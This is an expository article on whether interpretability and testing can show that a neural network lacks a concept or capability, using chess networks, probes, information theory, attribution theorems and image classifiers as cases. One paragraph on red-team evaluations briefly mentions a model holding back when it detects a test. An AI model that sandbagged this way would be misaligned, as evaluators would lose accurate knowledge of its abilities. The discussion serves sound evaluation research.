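# Whether Explanations of Neural Networks Can Show What a Model Lacks

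## What it means for a model to lack a concept

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than rules that someone wrote down. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers and still have no idea what it has learned. The field of interpretability tries to find out, and has produced many explanation methods, which turn a network's workings into something a person can read. Most of these methods identify what is present, such as the part of a photograph that led a classifier to answer "dog". People who rely on networks often want to know what a model lacks. A doctor may want to know which diseases a diagnostic model never learned to recognise, and a safety team may want to establish that a language model has no knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

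Questions about what neural networks lack are older than the methods for explaining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back, in its history of the field, to a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on which functions particular network designs could and could not represent. The book's results contributed to a temporary decline in neural network research. Minsky and Papert could reason about a design on paper, but for a trained network the question is harder even to state, because "the model lacks concept C" can mean several different things.

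### Networks and the methods for explaining them

A network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. For example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes in an encoding of where the pieces stand and passes it through twenty layers with 16,384 activations each. It then outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the game's result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers who studied neurons one at a time found that many respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One proposed reason is that a network represents more concepts in a layer than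 the layer has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons.

Five families of method come up again and again in this subject.

- **Attribution** scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced the output. Different attribution methods can give quite different scores for the same prediction.
- **Feature visualization** looks for whatever excites one part of the network most, by collecting or synthesising inputs that activate it strongly. In early image networks it revealed edges in the first layers and more complex patterns deeper in.
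- **Probes** are small models that researchers train to predict a concept from another network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the concept is decodable.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. People then look at the inputs that switch on each item and give it a name.
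- **Circuits** are small parts of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The usual test is to switch off or swap some activations and watch what happens to the output.

Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research by its starting point. Some researchers take the network apart and then ask what each part does, while others begin with a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The difference matters for questions about absence. A probe, which takes the second approach, tests for one named concept. A dictionary of features, which takes the first, lists only the features that were found. If it has no entry for C, the network may lack C, the dictionary may have missed it, or whoever labelled the entries may have failed to recognise it.

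### Three senses of lacking a concept

A concept here is a property of inputs that people can name and label. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) defined a concept more precisely as a function from a chess position to a number. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more, including pins. A pinned piece cannot move away without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. If the piece behind it is the king, the pin is absolute and the rules forbid the move.

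Suppose someone announces that a chess network lacks the concept "pinned piece".

Someone who says a chess network lacks the concept of a pin may mean that pins are not decodable from its activations. To test for this, McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games, balanced them so that half contained the concept being tested, and trained a probe at every layer and at many points in training. A score of 0 meant the probe did no better than guessing, and 1 meant perfect prediction. Many concepts scored high, but a few stayed near zero throughout, and pawn concepts scored poorly more often than others. However, the input already contains the whole board position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the pins itself, whatever the network had learned. "Not decodable" therefore always means not decodable by a probe of a certain strength at a certain layer, an idea formalized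 in the theory of usable information. McGrath and colleagues also saw no clear threshold between 0 and 1 at which a concept counts as definitely present or absent.

Even the wording of the labels can decide whether a probe finds a concept. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two studies of a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The first team used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. A second team labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, and simple linear probes succeeded. A researcher who had tried only linear probes with the colour labels would have reported that the network had no simple representation of the board.

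The announcement could also mean that information about pins can be decoded from the network but doesn't affect its moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes could read the opponent's future moves from a chess network, but experiments that swapped activations gave no conclusive evidence that those moves affected its choice. To establish whether a network uses pins, a researcher would have to change the pin and nothing else, which editing the board rarely allows. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, where no edit can remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without putting the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it may push the network into states it never meets in play, where its output stops making sense. An edit that leaves the move unchanged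 is also hard to interpret. Yetman points out that if two parts of the network each suffice to produce a move, disabling one won't change the move, even though both played a causal role.

The remaining possibility is that the network uses pins in its ordinary play but cannot use them for new tasks. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto, which should help its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A chess network might use pins only to rule out illegal moves. If it then had to learn, from a handful of examples, a variant of chess in which every pinned enemy piece earns a point, it might do no better than a network that had never encoded pins.

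There is less evidence on this last sense. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but plays close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. They trained probes on standard positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts (roughly, secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the center. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks a real grasp of the concepts. The probe results alone do not establish this, because accuracy would also drop if the network encoded outposts somewhat differently in unfamiliar positions, so that a pattern fitted to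 standard positions transferred badly. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better on outposts, but they had just 40 training examples of each concept. The network's weak play at Chess960 is more direct evidence, though it does not show that any particular concept is the cause.

A model can lack a concept in one of these senses but not in another. If a layer held no information about pins, nothing after that layer could use them. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the network may store and use the concept in a form the probe cannot read. A network may also hold information that it does not use now but could use after a little retraining. And a concept can help the network in one task without helping in another.

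Yetman's own account of representation is similar. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so failing one of them does not by itself show that a network lacks a representation of the feature.

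Lacking a concept is different from encoding the absence of something in the input. A neuron that responds more strongly when no piece on the board is pinned encodes such an absence, and the network needs the concept of a pin to do that.

### Failing and being unable

One wrong move in a position full of pins does not show that a network was unable to find the right one. Yetman gives the example of a driver called Maha, who sets out to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She could have a perfectly good map and be stopped by roadworks, or she could have no map and still arrive by trying every street.

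In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) give a real example from chess. They examined the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search that normally accompanies it. They fed each intermediate layer's activations into the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

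A middle layer could produce a winning move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues looked for further evidence that the network had worked out the solution. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first just before the final feed-forward step. Probes could read a later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. Cutting a connection that carries information about that later move made the correct first move less likely.

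A preference for safe play, which grows in the late layers, seems to have overridden the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Some of that gain may come from a general push towards attack, which chess puzzles reward. On a broader set, the same change also led the network to solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and made it fail 129 that it used to get right. However, the evidence from the middle layers does not depend on this experiment, and it is enough to rule out the simplest explanation of these errors, that the network could not find the move.

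To say that a model cannot do something is to claim that it would fail however it was asked, and no list of failures can prove that. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence is one of the tasks that require looking inside the model. This leaves open whether looking inside is enough.

### Faithful, plausible, calibrated

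Explanations can also mislead people about what a model has. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. Much earlier work had blurred this distinction. Suppose a program tells a chess student that a network moved its rook to attack a pinned knight. The explanation is plausible if a grandmaster finds it convincing, but it is faithful only if the pin influenced the move. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might read the stated reasons behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake them for the model's real ones.

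An explanation can also be useful without showing why a model fails. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about why the model was wrong.

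Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation, so it leaves things out and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. The model may therefore have a concept that the explanation omits.

Calibration and abstention concern what models convey about their own limits. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Abstention is declining to answer, as when a chatbot replies "I don't know" to a question about who won a village chess tournament in 1931. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how serious a mistake would be. A calibrated model may still give no clue about which concept it lacks.

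### Why a null result needs more support than a find

A researcher can show that a network uses pins by finding one internal state that tracks pins and changes the network's moves when altered. The finding needs to be checked, because a probe can learn a task by itself or detect something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. If the finding passes such checks, it holds regardless of how many other searches failed.

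A null result leaves open whether the concept was absent or the search was poor. McGrath and colleagues describe how a search can fail even when the network has all the information. A network might mark the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player to move can capture it. The researchers' probes could use only a small share of the activations, to keep the probes from learning too much on their own. Such a probe would use the squares where the queen can most often be captured and miss the rest, so its score would suggest that the network had only part of the concept. The same could happen with pins, which can occur almost anywhere on the board.

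Yetman likens a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but a child getting lost proves little about the adult. One failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent, but Yetman considers the failure of every probe researchers try to be strong, though revisable, evidence. Its strength depends on whether those probes would have found the concept had it been there. A null result is worth taking seriously if the probe detects the concept in 95 of 100 networks that have it, but at 40 of 100, the probe would often miss a concept that is present. This rate is the method's sensitivity. Researchers cannot infer it from the null result, so they have to measure it on networks they already know have the concept.

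## What mathematics says about proving absence

Proving one kind of absence would not require an estimate of a method's sensitivity. If a layer contained no information about pins, every search for them in that layer would fail. Information theory makes this idea exact, but it also shows why researchers can rarely use it.

### Information and its readers

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a concept, H(Y), is 1 bit if the concept is present in a random half of all inputs, and 0 if everyone knows the answer in advance. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once someone has observed X. The difference between them, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the mutual information. According to the data processing inequality, applying a function t to X can never increase it:

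I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Each layer of a network is a function of what came before, so information about a concept cannot increase on the way to the output. If one layer has no information about the concept, and later layers depend on the input only through that layer, they have none either.

In practice, the information that a network's activations carry about a concept is hardly ever zero. A chess position determines whether a piece is pinned, so if a layer's activations differ for every two different positions, they carry all the information about pins that the board does, even if the network is untrained. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe the same result for language models in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Under mild conditions, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about any task as the original sentence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues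 (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve the information just as well. By this measure, almost no network lacks a concept that its input determines.

Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes a reader whose computing power is limited. In the paper's example, intercepted coded messages are full of information, in Shannon's sense, about an opponent's plans, but they are worthless to anyone who can't break the code.

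Their definition starts from a family of readers, V, which is the set of prediction rules that a probe may choose from. A reader assigns a probability to each possible label, and its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in V can achieve with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

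I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals the mutual information. Adding readers to V can only lower H_V(Y | X) or leave it unchanged, because the best of the old readers is still available. H_V(Y) could fall too, but not for ordinary probes, which can output any fixed probability and so already reach its minimum, the entropy of the labels. With such probes, adding readers can raise V-information from zero to a positive number but never the reverse. V-information can also violate the data processing inequality, because a layer that decodes a message creates usable information. Much of the purpose of a network's layers is to do this.

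A small example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose a layer holds two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, and the concept is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The bits determine the concept, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let V contain only logistic probes. A logistic probe computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability that the concept is present, with z = 0 meaning 50%. Define the margin on an input as z if the concept is present and −z if it is absent, so that a large positive margin means a small loss. Over the four possible inputs, the margins add up to

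(w₂ + b) + (w₁ + b) − b − (w₁ + w₂ + b) = 0

whatever the weights are. Log loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss is lowest when all four margins are zero. The best logistic probe therefore answers 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without seeing the bits, and the V-information is 0.

Now add the product x₁x₂ to the probe's inputs. The score c(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½) is c/2 when the XOR is 1 and −c/2 when it is 0. As c grows the loss approaches zero, and the V-information rises to the full bit. Nothing in the layer has changed. (Even the choice of log loss matters here, since a linear rule scored on accuracy can get three of the four inputs right.)

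A failed probe therefore shows only that probes of the same class cannot read the information. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes failed with colour labels but succeeded with "mine" and "yours". This is probably because whether a piece is black is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player to move and whether that player is White.

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V, the family of functions used to read a layer, as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. For a claim of absence, the natural choice is a family that includes everything the network's later layers can compute. If no function in that family can recover the concept from a layer, the later layers can't either. Linear probes can compute far too little to support this conclusion.

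Rich families of probes need more data, though. V-information depends on the best probe in the family, which training may not find. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples by a term for the family's flexibility plus a term for chance, both of which typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Pimentel and Cotterell found that, with very few examples, high-dimensional activations such as those of the language model BERT made predictions worse because the probes overfitted. If a powerful probe trained on 40 examples finds nothing, the small sample may be the reason, even if the network has the information.

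Subtracting a baseline score from a probe's score, as researchers often do, can also produce a false null result. The baseline score comes from a probe that reads only simpler information, such as the identity of each word. Suppose a layer records part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run". A probe on this layer would do worse than one on the baseline, so the layer would seem to contain less grammatical information than the word identities alone. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving one probe both the baseline and the layer, and measuring how much the layer adds. In ELMo, an early language model, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between two layers when measured the usual way, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with their method. In another model, RoBERTa, information that had seemed to fade in the later layers persisted much deeper.

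### Features that matter but score zero

Attribution methods try to measure which features a model uses, and the obvious test is to delete a feature and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model answers yes if x₁ OR x₂ is present, and the input contains both. If either one is deleted, the other is still there and the answer stays yes. Both features therefore score zero, although they are the only features the model depends on.

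Deleting them together would reveal this. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, in effect adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the changes. Adding x₁ first changes the answer from no to yes, and adding it after x₂ changes nothing, so x₁ scores ½, as does x₂. Another popular method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

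SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't show that a feature is unused. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about every attribution method that, like these two, is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

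Completeness alone can force a feature's score to zero even when the model depends on that feature. In a loan model whose only feature is income, the score for an applicant's income must equal the output for that applicant minus the average output. If the applicant's output equals the average, the score is zero, however steeply the output rises or falls around that income.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

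- The feature has room to vary around the input in question, and the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks beyond toy size satisfy this. Linear models do not, and attribution works well on them.

Suppose a user applies some rule to a feature's score to decide whether the output responds to that feature near this input. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it reports a response when there is one, and its specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none. Under the theorem, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, so the rule is no better than random guessing. For example, answering "response" at random 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem's sensitivity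 and specificity are worst cases over all the models in the class, so it does not imply that SHAP is right only half the time on the models people actually train.

The proof uses the baseline, which makes the score depend on the model's output far from the input. For any behaviour near the input and any chosen score, one can change the model's output far away to produce that score while leaving its behaviour near the input unchanged. A model that ignores the feature can therefore receive the same score as one that relies on it, and that score can be zero.

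Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, where the worst case might never arise. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and varied one feature at a time around 20 test inputs to see which features affected the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every comparison. Simpler methods that look only near the input did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. People draw conclusions about absence from such scores. For example, in a study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

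Running the model many times works better. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate, a user can sample points around the input and report a response if any of them produces one. This never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of points grows. Suppose the output can change at most as fast as the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. Five evaluations guarantee a sensitivity of 92%, according to the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues. For ten features that may act together, a sensitivity of 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The limit on the rate of change is essential because the output could otherwise spike between the sampled points.

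### How far a null result moves belief

Few searches come with a guarantee like that, so most null results have to count as evidence of limited weight. Bayes' rule gives the weight. Suppose a researcher initially puts probability π on a concept being present. The search has sensitivity s and false alarm rate a, which is the probability of reporting the concept when it is absent. A null result can arise because the concept is present and the search missed it, with probability π(1 − s), or because it is absent and the search raised no false alarm, with probability (1 − π)(1 − a). The probability that the concept is present after a null result is therefore

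π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

With π = 0.5, a = 0.05 and s = 0.9, this is 0.05/0.525, or about 10%. With s = 0.5 it is 0.25/0.725, or about 34%.

| Sensitivity | Chance the concept is present after a null result, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9% |

The right-hand column applies to a large language model and a common concept, where absence would be surprising. In that case, even if a good search finds nothing, the concept is about as likely to be present as absent.

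Low sensitivity weakens a null result much more than a positive one. With sensitivity s and a false-positive rate a of 0.05, a positive result multiplies the odds that the concept is present by s/a, which falls from 18 to 10 when sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A null result divides those odds by (1 − a)/(1 − s), which falls from 9.5 to 1.9 over the same drop in sensitivity.

How much a negative result shows also depends on the test's false-alarm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to provoke such behaviour divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure divides those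 odds by only 1.5.

To measure sensitivity, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. For explanation methods, researchers can plant a shortcut in a classifier and see whether the method finds it, or check how often a feature dictionary has an entry for a concept that the network certainly has. Testing only a few known cases leaves the sensitivity very uncertain. If a method finds the concept in nine out of ten cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, and with that sensitivity the 10% in the table would become 29%.

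The control must also resemble the model being tested. If that model holds back when it detects a test, measuring the test's sensitivity on a cooperative model will overestimate it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants anyone who claims a model lacks an ability to provide evidence that the result isn't explained by the model holding back or the testers making too little effort. It also argues that confidence in such claims should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold.

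Repeating a search helps only if the attempts can fail for different reasons. Two independent searches with a sensitivity of 0.5 would bring the 34% down to 22%. But a hundred logistic probes on the XOR example would all fail for the same reason, so the last 99 would add no evidence.

### Ruling out a behaviour by testing

Testers can check for a behaviour without an explanation by having the model attempt it repeatedly. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence, testers need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires 299 attempts without a success. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or more, they need 2,995.

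Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation. After n cases without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, so a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication has ruled out only risks above 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The default hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, rather than the usual default of no effect, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. The developer can still reject it after one success, but at a 1% threshold this raises the required number of trials from 299 to 473. Claims about many capabilities at once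 need a correction, because each claim adds another chance of error. With the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, ten capabilities need 528 trials each, all without a success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derived a test that checks the evidence as it arrives and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them. High power is hard to achieve, because even a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 74% chance of producing no successes in 299 trials.

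A clean record still has some value, but it is less useful for telling low harm rates apart. In Kaur's calculations, 520 harmless responses divide the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14. They divide the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 1.3.

The arithmetic holds only if trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Messages in a conversation aren't independent either, so an expert who sends a hundred, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. For templated prompts, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, testers would need about 1,000 prompts to match 299 independent ones.

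*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several results of zero published by leading developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave its model 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its difficulty. None of these counts can be put directly into the formula.

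Testers also have to draw their trials from the situations they want to make claims about. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, it will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, never seeing a behavior in the test puts no limit on how often it occurs in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Since the queries came from ordinary users, the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

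When an AI agent fails every test of a task with several steps, what those failures show about deployment depends on what happens after the agent fails a step there. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which testers start an agent at the beginning of each step ten times and it always fails. If any failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start of the task, these results show, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than it was from the testers' prepared starting point. The tests do not check this assumption.

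This kind of testing cannot show that a model fails on every input rather than on nearly all of them. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* for models that are small logical circuits. If one circuit never shows the behaviour and another shows it on a single input chosen at random, testing a quarter of all possible inputs still leaves a 75% chance of getting identical answers from the two. Knowing more about the model can make testing more effective. If the model must be a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in some chosen positions is odd, then any two candidates disagree on half of all inputs, and a few random tests will tell them apart.

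The proof covers only testers who can see the model's answers but not its internals. Someone able to read the second circuit could find the exceptional input, which is wired in as a constant. Occasionally a model's design is enough to show that it lacks an ability, without any tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. That argument would not work for a concept that GPT-2 could have learned from text.

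## Image classifiers and features missing from the picture

GPT-2's design prevents it from processing audio, but an image classifier can in principle learn any concept that appears in its training pictures. Its design rarely shows which concepts it lacks, so researchers have to study the trained network, usually by asking why it gave a picture a particular label. Sometimes the reason is a feature that the picture does not contain. A classifier may label a photograph "Irish setter" partly because the dog has a setter's coat and partly because nothing in the photograph looks like a spaniel's snout. The network must have the concept of a snout to respond to its absence, as with the neuron that responds when no chess piece is pinned.

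### Neurons that respond to an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence by comparing two versions of the same picture, one with a concept and one without. A neuron encodes the absence of the concept in that picture if

activation with the concept < activation without the concept

In a fruit fly's visual system, for example, rightward motion activates some neurons and leftward motion suppresses them. An approaching predator appears to grow, which creates motion in several directions at once, so these neurons help the fly distinguish it from something that is only moving right.

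To signal that a concept is missing, a neuron in an artificial network needs a negative weight on its input from a neuron that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive activation to keep it active in the concept's absence. This source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. Suppose a neuron computes 2 × (setter's coat) − 3 × (spaniel's snout), where each detector outputs 1 if it finds its feature and 0 if it does not. A photograph with only the setter's coat gives an activation of 2. If a spaniel's snout also appears, the activation falls to −1, which most image networks replace with 0.

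The usual explanation methods would miss that the neuron also responds to the absence of a snout. If a photograph shows a setter's coat but not its snout, an attribution method can give the coat a high score, but there are no snout pixels to score. Feature visualization would produce pictures with coats and no snouts, because those excite the neuron most. Someone who relied on both methods would conclude that the neuron detects only coats.

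### Finding the missing green pixel

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem and two remedies on a tiny network. Its inputs were black pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the pictures also had one green pixel, and the network was trained to classify each picture as "green" or "no green". One of its two internal channels came to detect red and blue, and the other green. The "no green" output was the first channel minus the second, averaged over the picture.

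On pictures without green, this output averaged 0.22. Adding a green pixel to the same pictures lowered the average to −0.11. Each pixel contributes separately to the output in this network, so one green pixel must cancel the contributions of about fifteen others.

Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero when its baseline is an all-black picture, because those pixels match the baseline. So on a picture without green, it attributes the "no green" answer to the red and blue pixels alone. The patches that most strongly activate the "no green" output also contain only those colours. But red and blue pixels are equally common in pictures with and without green, so they don't help tell the two apart.

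The first remedy is non-target attribution, which explains an output using pictures from other classes. The researchers took a picture with a green pixel and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the "no green" output, although "green" was the right answer. The green pixel received a strongly negative score.

The second remedy is to reverse feature visualization by searching for the patch that lowers the output most. This search has to use activations from before the network replaces negative values with zero, because afterward a patch that suppresses a neuron would look the same as one that has no effect on it. For the "no green" output, the search returned a patch with a green pixel.

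Both remedies also showed that red pixels suppress the "green" output, even though they carry no information about the right answer. The trained weights confirm this, since the weights for one output are roughly the reverse of the weights for the other. Hesse and colleagues also tried an older method that swaps patches between two pictures until the label changes. It picked out the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

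The negative score on the green pixel is evidence that this network *has* the concept "green", in the sense of using it. If a network had never learned to detect green, both remedies would find nothing, but they could also find nothing because they weren't sensitive enough.

### Encoded absences in larger networks

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each channel in a network's last main layer, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, one of the three networks, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. The small drop with a random patch shows the effect of the pasting itself. In ResNet-50, the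 corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03.

These patches suppressed all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer, according to a statistical test. The high counts are not very surprising, because the definition requires only that some pattern lowers a channel's activation, and the researchers had picked the patches that gave the lowest activations in the whole collection. The result shows that suppression is common, but it does not show that each channel responds to the absence of something a person could name.

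Some channels do seem to encode absences. One ResNet-50 channel that matters for recognising border collies responds least to patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Encoding the absence of Leonberger features would be a sensible way to rule out a similar breed. However, for each illustration, Hesse and colleagues chose three patches by hand from the eight with the lowest responses, and the full sets of eight mix several concepts.

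Suppression can also change a network's answer. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the channel that contributed most to the answer and pasted its eight least activating patches into the photograph. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

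A test on photographs of skin lesions shows the practical consequences most clearly. In a widely used collection, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a network can learn to rely on the patch instead of the skin. Hesse and colleagues made this shortcut fully reliable in training by adding a coloured patch to every benign picture and to no malignant one. An existing remedy penalises the network during training if attribution for the "benign" answer falls on the patch. This discourages the rule "patch, therefore benign", but the network can still learn "no patch, therefore malignant". The researchers therefore added a second penalty for when attribution for the "malignant" answer falls on the patch.

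| Training | Accuracy with patches on benign lesions | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for relying on presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for relying on presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The last column is the hardest test, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer every time. The second penalty raised accuracy there from 0.41 to 0.59, but guessing would score 0.50, and the network still missed 57% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. A network that ignored the patches should do about as well wherever they appeared, so Hesse and colleagues seem too generous when they conclude that their method removes the bias. They base this on pictures without patches, where the network's accuracy matches the 0.81 of one trained on unbiased data. The method also requires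 someone to mark the patches in the training pictures, so it can only correct a shortcut that people already know about.

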